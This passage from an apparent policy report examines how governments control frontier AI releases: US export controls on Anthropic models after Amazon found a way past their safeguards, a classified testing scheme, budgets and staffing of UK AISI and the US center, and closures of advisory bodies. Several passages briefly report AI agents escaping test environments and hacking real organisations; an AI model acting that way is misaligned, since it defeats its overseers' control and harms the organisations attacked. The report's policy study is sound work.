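Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick found the safeguards appropriate and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration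 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

The US center helped decide when the controls ended. A US official told Axios that the center and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the testers thought the safeguards were strong in general but wanted this gap closed.

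It is less clear whether the center had any part in the original decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the US center, according to S&P Global (2026). If the center examined Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent the letter, it had about a day to do so. A dated test report would show whether Lutnick acted on expert advice or asked for it afterwards.

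Such a report is unlikely to appear soon. Two days before the letter, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the center had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The center still issues guidance on testing, and NIST has also posted an item from the center on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

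The technical case for the letter looks weak on the public evidence. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much less capable ones, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. An administration official replied that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. That is a fair point if a small gap in the safeguards could expose the stronger abilities behind them, but the letter included no details showing that it could.

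### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that relied on cooperation. According to a lobbying firm's note, BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected an earlier draft on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

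The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA director determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
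4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30-day period comes before a limited release to partners, which may happen well before a public launch. The developer can also decline to take part, so the NSA director can label a model but cannot stop its release.

The order gives Commerce a minor role and does not mention the US center. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary through NIST, the center's parent institute, when they design the scheme, but the NSA director does not have to consult anyone from Commerce about covered models. Yet the center's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems.

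The order expressly avoids authorising any mandatory licence for AI models. That limit applies only to its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' powers under other laws. The June letter therefore did not contradict the order, though it made the voluntary scheme look much less optional. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the order's procedure.

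The government can also restrict a release without sending a letter. In late June, it asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and OpenAI agreed. The company had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused, so the request probably carried more weight than it would have a month earlier.

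### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials confirmed that the tests cover hacking abilities and that developers may refuse them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

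There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, which suggests that some testing was under way by then.

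A public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train for the tests. But secrecy means that nobody outside a few agencies can check the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as independent assessors. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since companies have no way of knowing who qualifies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's published rules on access to models.

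The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money and that major developers could stay out of the scheme. Thirty days may also be too short to find every serious risk.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, after meeting the heads of large AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson; the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael; and the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff and have no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

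The task force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It also has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The task force also includes the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries, and Sacks.

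The force as a body is at level 1, but several of its members hold considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over AI agents that escaped from test environments. A company that disagrees with him in a coordination meeting may soon have to answer his agency's demands for documents. South Korea's AI committee similarly draws authority from the president, who chairs it.

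| US measure | Who decides | On whose advice | The US center's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive of 12 June | The commerce secretary, at the president's direction | Amazon's warning, and a government evaluation of uncertain date | Tested the safeguards and, with the NSA, rejected the first fixes |
| "Covered frontier model" label | The NSA director | White House offices, CISA and defence officials | None in the order |
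| Testing framework of August | Each developer decides whether to take part | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed it | Unknown; the order requires only that its parent, NIST, be consulted |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | The force's leaders and members | None announced |

### China's filing system

China also separates the body that can block AI services from the body that brings together its safety experts. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has required companies to complete a filing before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, a company submits a safety assessment, officials test the service, and the company cannot properly launch it until they accept the filing. CAC counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024.

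The CAC meets the criterion for level 5 for services of this kind. Its control covers only what companies offer to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model or use it internally without a filing. The tests also deal mostly with political and other forbidden content, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, by contrast, cannot demand a model or delay a service, so it is at level 1. Leading universities and research institutes launched it in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. It links their research and represents Chinese experts abroad.

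Chinese experts have more influence over releases when they help write technical standards. Under the 2024 standard for these services, for example, a company had to sample at least 1,000 test questions and find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. The people who choose the questions and the pass mark affect every filing, though the regulator still decides whether to accept their work. American experts would need a security clearance and an invitation to help set the NSA's classified threshold.

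### Does power follow legal tools or expertise?

These cases suggest that in a crisis, power goes to agencies that already hold statutory tools and secrecy clearances, not to the body with the most AI expertise. One reason is speed. Lutnick could sign a letter on the afternoon of 12 June, when Congress had no time to pass a law. An adviser's warning also has no legal effect on a company, and presidents may not want to let technical staff make decisions that affect allies and large businesses.

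How the controls ended is evidence against the proposition. If the official who spoke to Axios is right, the US center helped keep two commercial models offline by rejecting the first fixes. Lutnick could have lifted the controls anyway, but he would have had to overrule testers in his own department. For part of June, then, a level 1 body had de facto authority over a release. It shared that authority with the NSA, so its separate influence is hard to measure.

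The NSA may also know more than the center about hacking, the danger at issue, so the executive order could have given it the leading role as much for its expertise as for its clearances. A crisis over a different danger, such as a model that deceives its testers, would make it easier to tell which mattered more.

Existing legal tools also only partly explain who can stop a release. Export law fitted the problem badly, and to use it BIS had to depart from its own earlier advice. Treasury had no obvious power over AI models, yet Jassy's warning went to Bessent, and the executive order puts Treasury first among the agencies designing the framework. OpenAI slowed its release after a request that needed no statute. These events fit a simpler explanation, that the president's closest officials decide what they want and then look for a legal basis if a company resists.

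Amazon's role fits Aghion and Tirole's theory better than the proposition does. Officials were in a hurry and could not easily judge the danger themselves, so Amazon, a private company with a test result, had more influence than any government adviser. Amazon had no formal authority, and its interests were complicated because it both invested in Anthropic and sold AI services.

Burnham's response to UK AISI's letter is a partial exception. The institute had no statutory powers and didn't gain a veto, but it did get his attention.

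The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that stopping a model quickly takes a political leader who wants to stop it and, if the developer refuses, an existing legal power to force it. Experts have more influence over the conditions for lifting an order to stop a model, because by then officials have time to listen and need a reason to say the danger has passed. These conclusions rest mostly on one American episode, and the next could go differently.

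### Proposals for a lawful power to block

Members of both parties questioned how BIS was using its powers. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly came in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

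Even on the day it lost access to its own models, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Amodei, who opposed a general pause, set out a fuller plan in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that Congress require frontier developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

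A power over training could address dangers that arise before a model's release. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organisations in July did so during testing. The June letter controlled only foreigners' access to existing models. But blocking training is harder to justify in an individual case, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to rely on forecasts, earlier models and the developer's plans.

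Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this before, saying the company stoked fear about AI risk (Fortune, 2026). The worry is reasonable. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $500 million. A regulator would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it oversees, and evaluators who work inside a laboratory for years may come to see its problems as its managers do.

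Parts of the plan weaken this charge. A 60-to-90-day wait would do most harm to whoever has the strongest model, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Congress could also exempt smaller developers. Anthropic does have a selfish reason to want a statute, since clear limits would protect it from another sudden letter, but those limits would also protect its competitors.

Relying on private letters and requests also leaves room for favouritism. RUSI warns that without common standards, each developer negotiates with Washington alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape the company's business. An official could pressure one company and spare another without publishing a reason. Sacks defended the June controls as a reluctant response to Amodei's refusal to act, and perhaps they were, but a published test would let outsiders judge whether they were justified.

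Congress has moved cautiously so far. A June 2026 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a process for evaluating frontier systems through voluntary agreements. Another bill, which the Congressional Research Service mentions, would require certain models to be evaluated before release. Neither approach by itself establishes who could act on a bad evaluation result.

UK AISI could be given a duty to report severe dangers, and the same duty would suit the US center. If the center reported such a danger, the commerce secretary would have to decide within a few days whether to block the release, and the developer could appeal to a court. This would raise the center to level 4 and leave the veto with an official who answers to the president and Congress.

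The value of such a finding depends on how many warnings are false. Suppose officials receive 100 reports of broken safeguards, of which 5 involve a serious danger. If they block a model after every report, they interrupt 95 releases needlessly. Now suppose the center runs a quick test that confirms 4 of the 5 real dangers and wrongly confirms 10 of the 95 harmless cases. If officials act only on confirmed reports, they interrupt 10 releases needlessly but miss one dangerous model.

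These figures are invented, but they show why neither speed nor testing is enough on its own. One missed danger could do more harm than dozens of interruptions. A law could therefore allow an emergency order that lapses after, say, 72 hours unless the center confirms the danger. Under that rule, the controls of 12 June would have ended by the evening of 15 June unless the government had a test result to justify them.

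## Budgets and staff

A government can confirm a danger within 72 hours only if it already employs people who can test the model. Hiring them takes steady funding, which varies greatly between governments. In 2026 Britain planned to spend about eight times as much on UK AISI as the United States spent on its center.

### How money becomes influence

A researcher with a secure job at a company has little reason to take a government post that may end with the next budget. If an institute needs six months to recruit and vet someone, it can promise the new employee only six months of work under a one-year budget, compared with three and a half years under a four-year budget.

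Employees who stay can run tests that ministers could otherwise get only from the developers, and they build up a record of earlier results. UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the annual report of Britain's science department. That record gave weight to the institute's comparison of Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models, which a new institute with the same budget could not have made.

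Better knowledge gives an advisory body influence only if the minister wants it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Funding may also fail to produce that knowledge if salaries are too low to attract good testers or if developers withhold their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2026.

### What the main bodies have

The British budget figures below come from DSIT's research spending plans (2025), and the American ones mainly from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Conversions use $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

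| | UK AISI | The US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual money | £60 million planned for 2026/27 (about $80 million) | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 (about £7.5 million) | Part of the Commission's budget |
| How long it lasts | Four years, to March 2030 | One year at a time | Yearly EU budgets within a seven-year plan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | "Tiny", according to ABC News (November 2026) | About 140, with 36 in the unit that evaluates models (mid-2026) |
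| Host | Science department | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | European Commission |

Other countries chose different hosts. Canada's industry department runs its institute, and the 2024 federal budget provided C$50 million for it over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. Japan placed its institute in a public agency for information technology, South Korea in a state-funded electronics research institute, and Singapore at a university. India's IT ministry works through a network of universities and research bodies, and Australia's institute is part of its industry department. These hosts can lend staff and computers that don't appear in an institute's budget, so a small budget may understate what an institute can do.

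Announcements about general AI spending can make a safety institute's budget look larger than it is. The large AI packages in South Korea and Canada mostly pay for computing, research and support for companies. Counting them as money for safety testing would make both countries' institutes seem far richer than Britain's.

### Eight to one

Congress's fiscal 2026 agreement provides "no less than" $55 million for AI research at NIST, of which "up to" $10 million is for the US center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less on the center and still follow Congress's direction. Congress has to renew the money every year, and in April 2026 a group of House members asked their colleagues to make NIST's AI work a priority in the next round (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*,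 2026).

Britain planned further ahead. The government's June 2025 Spending Review set aside £240 million for UK AISI, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT divided this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". This was a cut from £66 million in 2025/26. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years.

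ABC News put the US center's budget at about one eighth of UK AISI's. That ratio matches the £60 million planned for UK AISI, but measured against the previous year's £66 million it would be closer to one ninth. In 2025/26 UK AISI spent up to £660,000 for each of its roughly 100 technical employees, a figure that includes the cost of computing, grants and other staff. At the same rate, $10 million would support about 11 technical employees.

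The ratio partly reflects the size of the two hosts, since DSIT funds most of Britain's public research and NIST is a single institute. Testing is a small share of spending at both. The center's $10 million is about 0.5% of NIST's $1.85 billion, and UK AISI's £240 million is about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion DSIT will spend on research over the same four years.

The eight-to-one ratio also overstates the difference between what the two governments can find out. The NSA, which worked with the US center on Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, has its own budget and hackers. UK AISI spends part of its budget on research well beyond testing new models, such as studies of how AI might influence people's opinions. It also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, according to AI Security Institute's *About*, which are not in its budget either.

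The gap will widen. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" for UK AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget followed four days later. The announcement did not state how many years the money covers, which makes a large difference to the comparison:

| If Britain spends the £120 million | UK AISI's annual budget | Multiple of the US center's $10 million |
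|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £90 million | 12 |
| Evenly over the last three of those years | £100 million | 13 |
| In a single year | £180 million in that year | 24 |

A single year seems unlikely, because an institute of this size could hardly triple its spending and then shrink again.

American legislators have considered a much larger budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, in a separate spending law. Obernolte also proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million, more than Britain's planned £60 million, because legislators expected the center to take on extra work. FedScoop reported that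 he then withdrew the proposal, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it.

### Pay, vetting and secondments

UK AISI tops up civil service pay with an allowance for technical skill. Its job advertisement, AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, lists the whole scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
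|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The advertised job falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. At the highest level, an allowance makes up almost half of the salary. The allowance costs the government less than an equal raise in base pay would, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. For someone on £145,000, that contribution is about £21,600, instead of about £42,000 if it applied to the full salary.

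Even these salaries take a modest share of the institute's money. If 100 technical employees earned £110,000 each, the middle of level 5, they would cost about £12.8 million a year with pensions, or about a fifth of its £66 million. The institute could afford to pay more, but this would be awkward in a department where other civil servants of the same grade earn little more than the base salary.

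Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. The institute competes by offering things companies cannot, including early access to models from several competing developers and research without pressure to ship a product. Access to models therefore helps with recruitment as well as testing. If the interruption of September 2026 had lasted for months, some staff might have had less reason to stay.

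Peter Wallich, a former adviser at UK AISI, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. Recruiters who hide applicants' names, or score everyone in the same standard interview, may overlook a specialist who is well known in a small field. These methods exist to prevent favouritism, so relaxing them risks allowing it. UK AISI tried a compromise it calls "Class Approvals", which speeds up hiring but keeps the interviews and oversight.

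Security clearance is harder to speed up. According to AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. But the two lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A leading researcher who arrives from Toronto may start work within months but wait two years to read secret material. This weakens one of the institute's main attractions for developers, its access to what the state knows about weapons and cyberattacks. Managers can put foreign experts on open research, because some jobs need no vetting, but then the people who understand the models best may not know about the threats.

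The institute also takes people on secondment, meaning they work there temporarily while another employer keeps their job open. A professor, for example, can join for a year without giving up a university post. But secondees take their experience with them when they leave, and they may hesitate to criticise the organisation they will return to.

### Staff and money from developers

Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at the companies that build them. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute. People also move from the institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first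 director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Former company researchers know where a developer is likely to have cut corners. But they may own its shares or have friends there, and a tester who hopes for a job at the company has a financial reason to be lenient. Someone earning £145,000 in government gives up £290,000 a year if the company would pay three times as much. None of this shows that any of the people named here favoured a former or future employer.

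The usual remedies for conflicts of interest work poorly in such a small field. An institute can make new staff sell their shares, which addresses their financial interest but not their loyalty. It can keep a former OpenAI employee away from OpenAI's models, but there are only a few leading developers, so this excludes the employee from much of the work. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after leaving would help more, but it would discourage good candidates, many of whom would come only if they could go back. The EU was stricter with its scientific panel, whose members may not work for an AI developer. That rule was easier to impose because panel members keep their main jobs, often at universities.

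Developers also give money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as intended. With support from Microsoft and others, the project had more than £27 million. OpenAI's pledge gives it little direct influence over the institute's testers, because the amount is small compared with the institute's own budget and the project supports a wide research effort. The funding would matter more if the project came to depend on companies whose models the institute tests.

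HM Treasury announced that the British government is spending £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their stated value, since a developer pays only for the computing. But the laboratory could find it hard to replace the credits if a company withdrew.

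American drug regulation offers an alternative to voluntary gifts. Companies that apply to sell a new medicine pay the FDA a fee, set under a statute, that helps fund its reviewers. Critics worry that this makes the agency too friendly to industry, but a company cannot withhold the fee because it disliked the last decision.

### Unpaid councils

An institute can have far more working time than a council. The members of Ireland's AI Advisory Council might together contribute 75 to 225 days a year. If each of UK AISI's 100 technical employees works 220 days, they contribute 22,000, or roughly 100 to 300 times as many. They can also work on one task continuously. An Irish council member might give an afternoon every few weeks, which is enough to comment on a draft but not to spend a month trying to break a model's safeguards.

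Some tasks require little money or staff. The Irish council's paper on intimate images needed people who could read the EU's AI Act closely and notice what it left out. A panel of volunteers can do that in a few meetings at almost no cost, and its members do not depend on the government for their salary. Volunteers with full-time jobs in industry bring knowledge that officials lack, although they bring their employers' interests too.

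How much a council's members can achieve often depends on its secretariat. When a ministry provides the staff, its officials prepare the papers and write up the conclusions, and they can easily steer both. America's National Security Commission on AI had its own employees, who could turn general advice into draft law. It never tested a model, but drafting was the skill its job needed.

The staff planned for Canada's new National Council on Artificial Intelligence is too small to check developers' claims about their models, so members will have to rely on Canada's safety institute or on the companies.

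### Does the money come first?

If resources produced authority, new tasks would follow new money. If authority attracted resources, money would follow the tasks. The dates fit neither pattern consistently:

| Body and date | Money and staff | Task or influence |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce, announced in April | An institute to test frontier models, announced in November |
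| UK, April 2026 | Planned budget falls from £66 million to £60 million a year | Ministers warn businesses after the Mythos tests |
| UK, October and November 2026 | £120 million more, announced in October | The prime minister promises that the institute will propose standards for the G20, in November |
| US, June 2026 | No increase | The center's tests help decide when export controls on two models end |
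| US, autumn 2026 | No increase | The White House asks the center's officials to report to it informally |
| EU, August 2026 | 36 people in the unit that evaluates models | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models take effect |

Britain in 2023 is the best example of funding coming before influence. The government paid for a team before anyone knew whether developers would let it test their models, and the team's quality then helped persuade them. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted both the team and the tests, so his support may have produced both the funding and the influence, without either causing the other.

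April 2026 is more informative because budget and influence moved in opposite directions. UK AISI's planned budget fell by 9% in the month when ministers relied on the institute most visibly. Influence evidently does not follow the budget from year to year. AISI's influence depended on staff and methods that earlier budgets had paid for, and on Anthropic's decision to build an unusually dangerous model. A prolonged cut would probably have done damage later, as staff left.

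The £120 million came after that success, and after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. HM Treasury had mentioned technical standards as a purpose of the money five weeks before Burnham promised them for the G20, so ministers probably planned the task and the funding together. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. UK AISI had studied that danger for years, yet ministers said a new unit would respond to it. The extra money let the institute investigate more, but gave it no right to compel developers to do anything.

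The US center has been given tasks without the money to match. ABC News reported that some people expect the center's informal reporting to the White House to change this, since being close to the president may make it easier to ask for money. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen, and more money would do the center little good if nobody trusted its results. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase the center's funding. A developer has good reasons to want competent testers, but it may also prefer a well-funded center to a regulator with the power to block its products.

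UK AISI is the clearest case of a well-funded body without power. It advertises itself as the best-resourced team of its kind in the world, which may be true, but it is still at level 1. The EU's scientific panel is at level 4, although it has only part-time members and relies on the AI Office for its secretariat.

The AI Office has far more staff than the panel but looks understaffed for a level 5 body. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of its 36-person evaluation unit. UK AISI has almost three times as many technical staff, though it cannot compel any of those companies to reply. The comparison is rough because the jobs differ, but the European evaluators can hardly check every answer closely. They will have to choose which companies to examine and trust much of what the others tell them.

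## How bodies were closed, renamed or put under new control

An AI body can be given a place in the budget and still close, or never start work. In May 2024 Australia's government budgeted for a permanent AI advisory body but never appointed any members. Governments have taken authority away from AI bodies in four ways: letting members' terms expire, abolishing the body, changing its mission, or moving it under someone else's control. Expiry and abolition put a body at level 0 on the six-level scale. A change of mission or control may leave its level unchanged, so the scale can miss a serious loss of authority.

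### Expiry: the UK AI Council

The British government founded its AI Council in 2019 to advise on AI policy, promote the technology and watch for new developments. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the company CogX, chaired it. The UK government's *AI Council* page lists 18 other members from universities, public bodies and companies, including DeepMind and Mastercard.

In March 2023 ministers promised to review the role of the UK's AI Council, which met for the last time on 21 June. The government's *AI Council* (2023), a notice of 7 July, said the council was closing because its members' terms of up to three years were ending. The science department would instead consult a wider group of experts on all its subjects.

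The end of the members' terms explains when the council closed, but not why ministers let it close. Three-year terms that began in 2019 had run out by the end of 2022, so ministers must already have renewed or replaced the first members, and they could have done so again. Letting a council expire is the easiest way to close it, because a minister doesn't have to dismiss anyone or make a new decision. Under American law, most federal advisory committees end after two years unless the government renews them. President Trump kept some of them going in autumn 2025 with an order, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (Federal Register, 2025).

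### Did the advisers miss large language models?

Former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague had given a weightier reason to close the AI Council when they called for its dissolution in a June 2023 report. They wrote that the government's advisory channels had overlooked language models and transformers, the network design behind them, "until ChatGPT was headline news" (quoted in Carter, *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*). They wanted ministers to give priority to advice from leading technology companies.

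The charge is serious, because watching for new technologies was part of the council's job. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a widely discussed language model, in 2020. But Blair and Hague blamed advisory channels in general, which also include civil servants, so their criticism does not prove that the council's members were silent. One member, Lila Ibrahim, worked at DeepMind, which was building such models. The council published minutes and a roadmap, so a researcher could check when language models first came up and whether officials responded. Relying on companies would also have a drawback, since those that saw the technology coming were selling it.

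No member appears to have answered the charge directly. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who sat on the AI Council and was interim chair of a second advisory board, at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), came closest. He called the new interest in artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) "a misleading framing", according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. He argued that even someone who accepted the idea still had to decide what to do about regulation now.

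In his answer, he disputes the government's priorities, but he doesn't show that the advisers had foreseen language models. The focus on advanced models looks justified in 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. But the taskforce that became UK AISI did not take over the older subjects, such as software that predicts welfare fraud.

### A board closed without an announcement

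The CDEI dealt with those older subjects. The government launched it in June 2018 to find gaps in the rules for data and AI and advise on filling them. Ministers considered giving it legal power to examine how public bodies used algorithms, which would have put it at level 3 or higher. A former senior official told The Record that staff had expected it to become a statutory or arm's-length body. Instead, the government absorbed it fully into the science department in early 2023.

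By then the centre had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, and the official said ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". One of its main products, published in November 2021, was a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they used. A former board member complained that central government departments had made little use of the form and that ministers had not promoted it in their 2023 plans for AI regulation.

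In August 2023 officials told the centre's eight-member advisory board that it would close. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, the board closed on 9 September, less than two months before the Bletchley summit. The department made no announcement and updated the board's web page without emailing subscribers. Lawrence said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision, which nobody had discussed with him beforehand.

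The department gave much the same explanation as it had for the AI Council, saying that the board had fixed terms and that a broader pool of experts would be more flexible. A former member told Computer Weekly that the board could have continued. This suggests that the department chose not to continue it, and that the end of the fixed terms was mainly a convenient time to stop.

Officials decide which experts in a pool to consult and about what, though the pool may contain more knowledge than a board of eight. The CDEI board kept minutes, and its members were appointed through the public appointments process. Together, they could raise subjects that no minister had asked about. The centre's staff carried on without them, and in February 2024 the department renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

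### Abolition: the Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security founded its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. According to the founding notice (Department of Homeland Security, 2024), the board was to advise the secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It was at level 1, although its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

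On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, acting secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees. In his letter, he said the aim was "eliminating the misuse of resources" and concentrating on national security, Reuters reported. The board had no members until 7 March, when the new secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished it along with seven other bodies. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites Trump's order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. Neither document includes any criticism of the board's advice or any reason related to AI.

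Because Huffman dismissed everyone at once, the episode shows what a statute can protect. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), sent Noem a protest with a list of 35 advisory committees and the legal basis of each. Comparing his list with the March notice gives this result:

| Legal basis in Peters's list | Committees | Lost their members in January | Abolished in March |
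|---|---|---|---|
| Created by Congress | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Created by a president or the department | 15 | 15 | 7 |

Noem also abolished an eighth body, which was not on the list. Committees established by statute lost all their members but were not themselves abolished in March, partly because the notice covered only "discretionary" committees, which a secretary may close alone. A committee without members gives no advice, but a later secretary can appoint new ones without having to re-establish the committee.

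The dismissals also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studies major cyberattacks, while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon hack of telephone companies. Another dismissed group advised on school safety, and its members included parents of children killed in school shootings, according to Education Week (2025). Peters wrote that a 2022 act required that board, but he also listed it among those the department had created, which suggests that a committee's legal basis can be unclear even to the senators who oversee it.

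### Australia's body without members

Australia dropped its planned AI advisory body but took months to admit this. Industry minister Ed Husic announced the plan in 2024, when a temporary expert group was already advising him on mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI ("guardrails"). The permanent body was meant to bring in independent advice from civil society, industry and universities. The budget included A$21.6 million for the body and for changes to the National AI Centre, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025).

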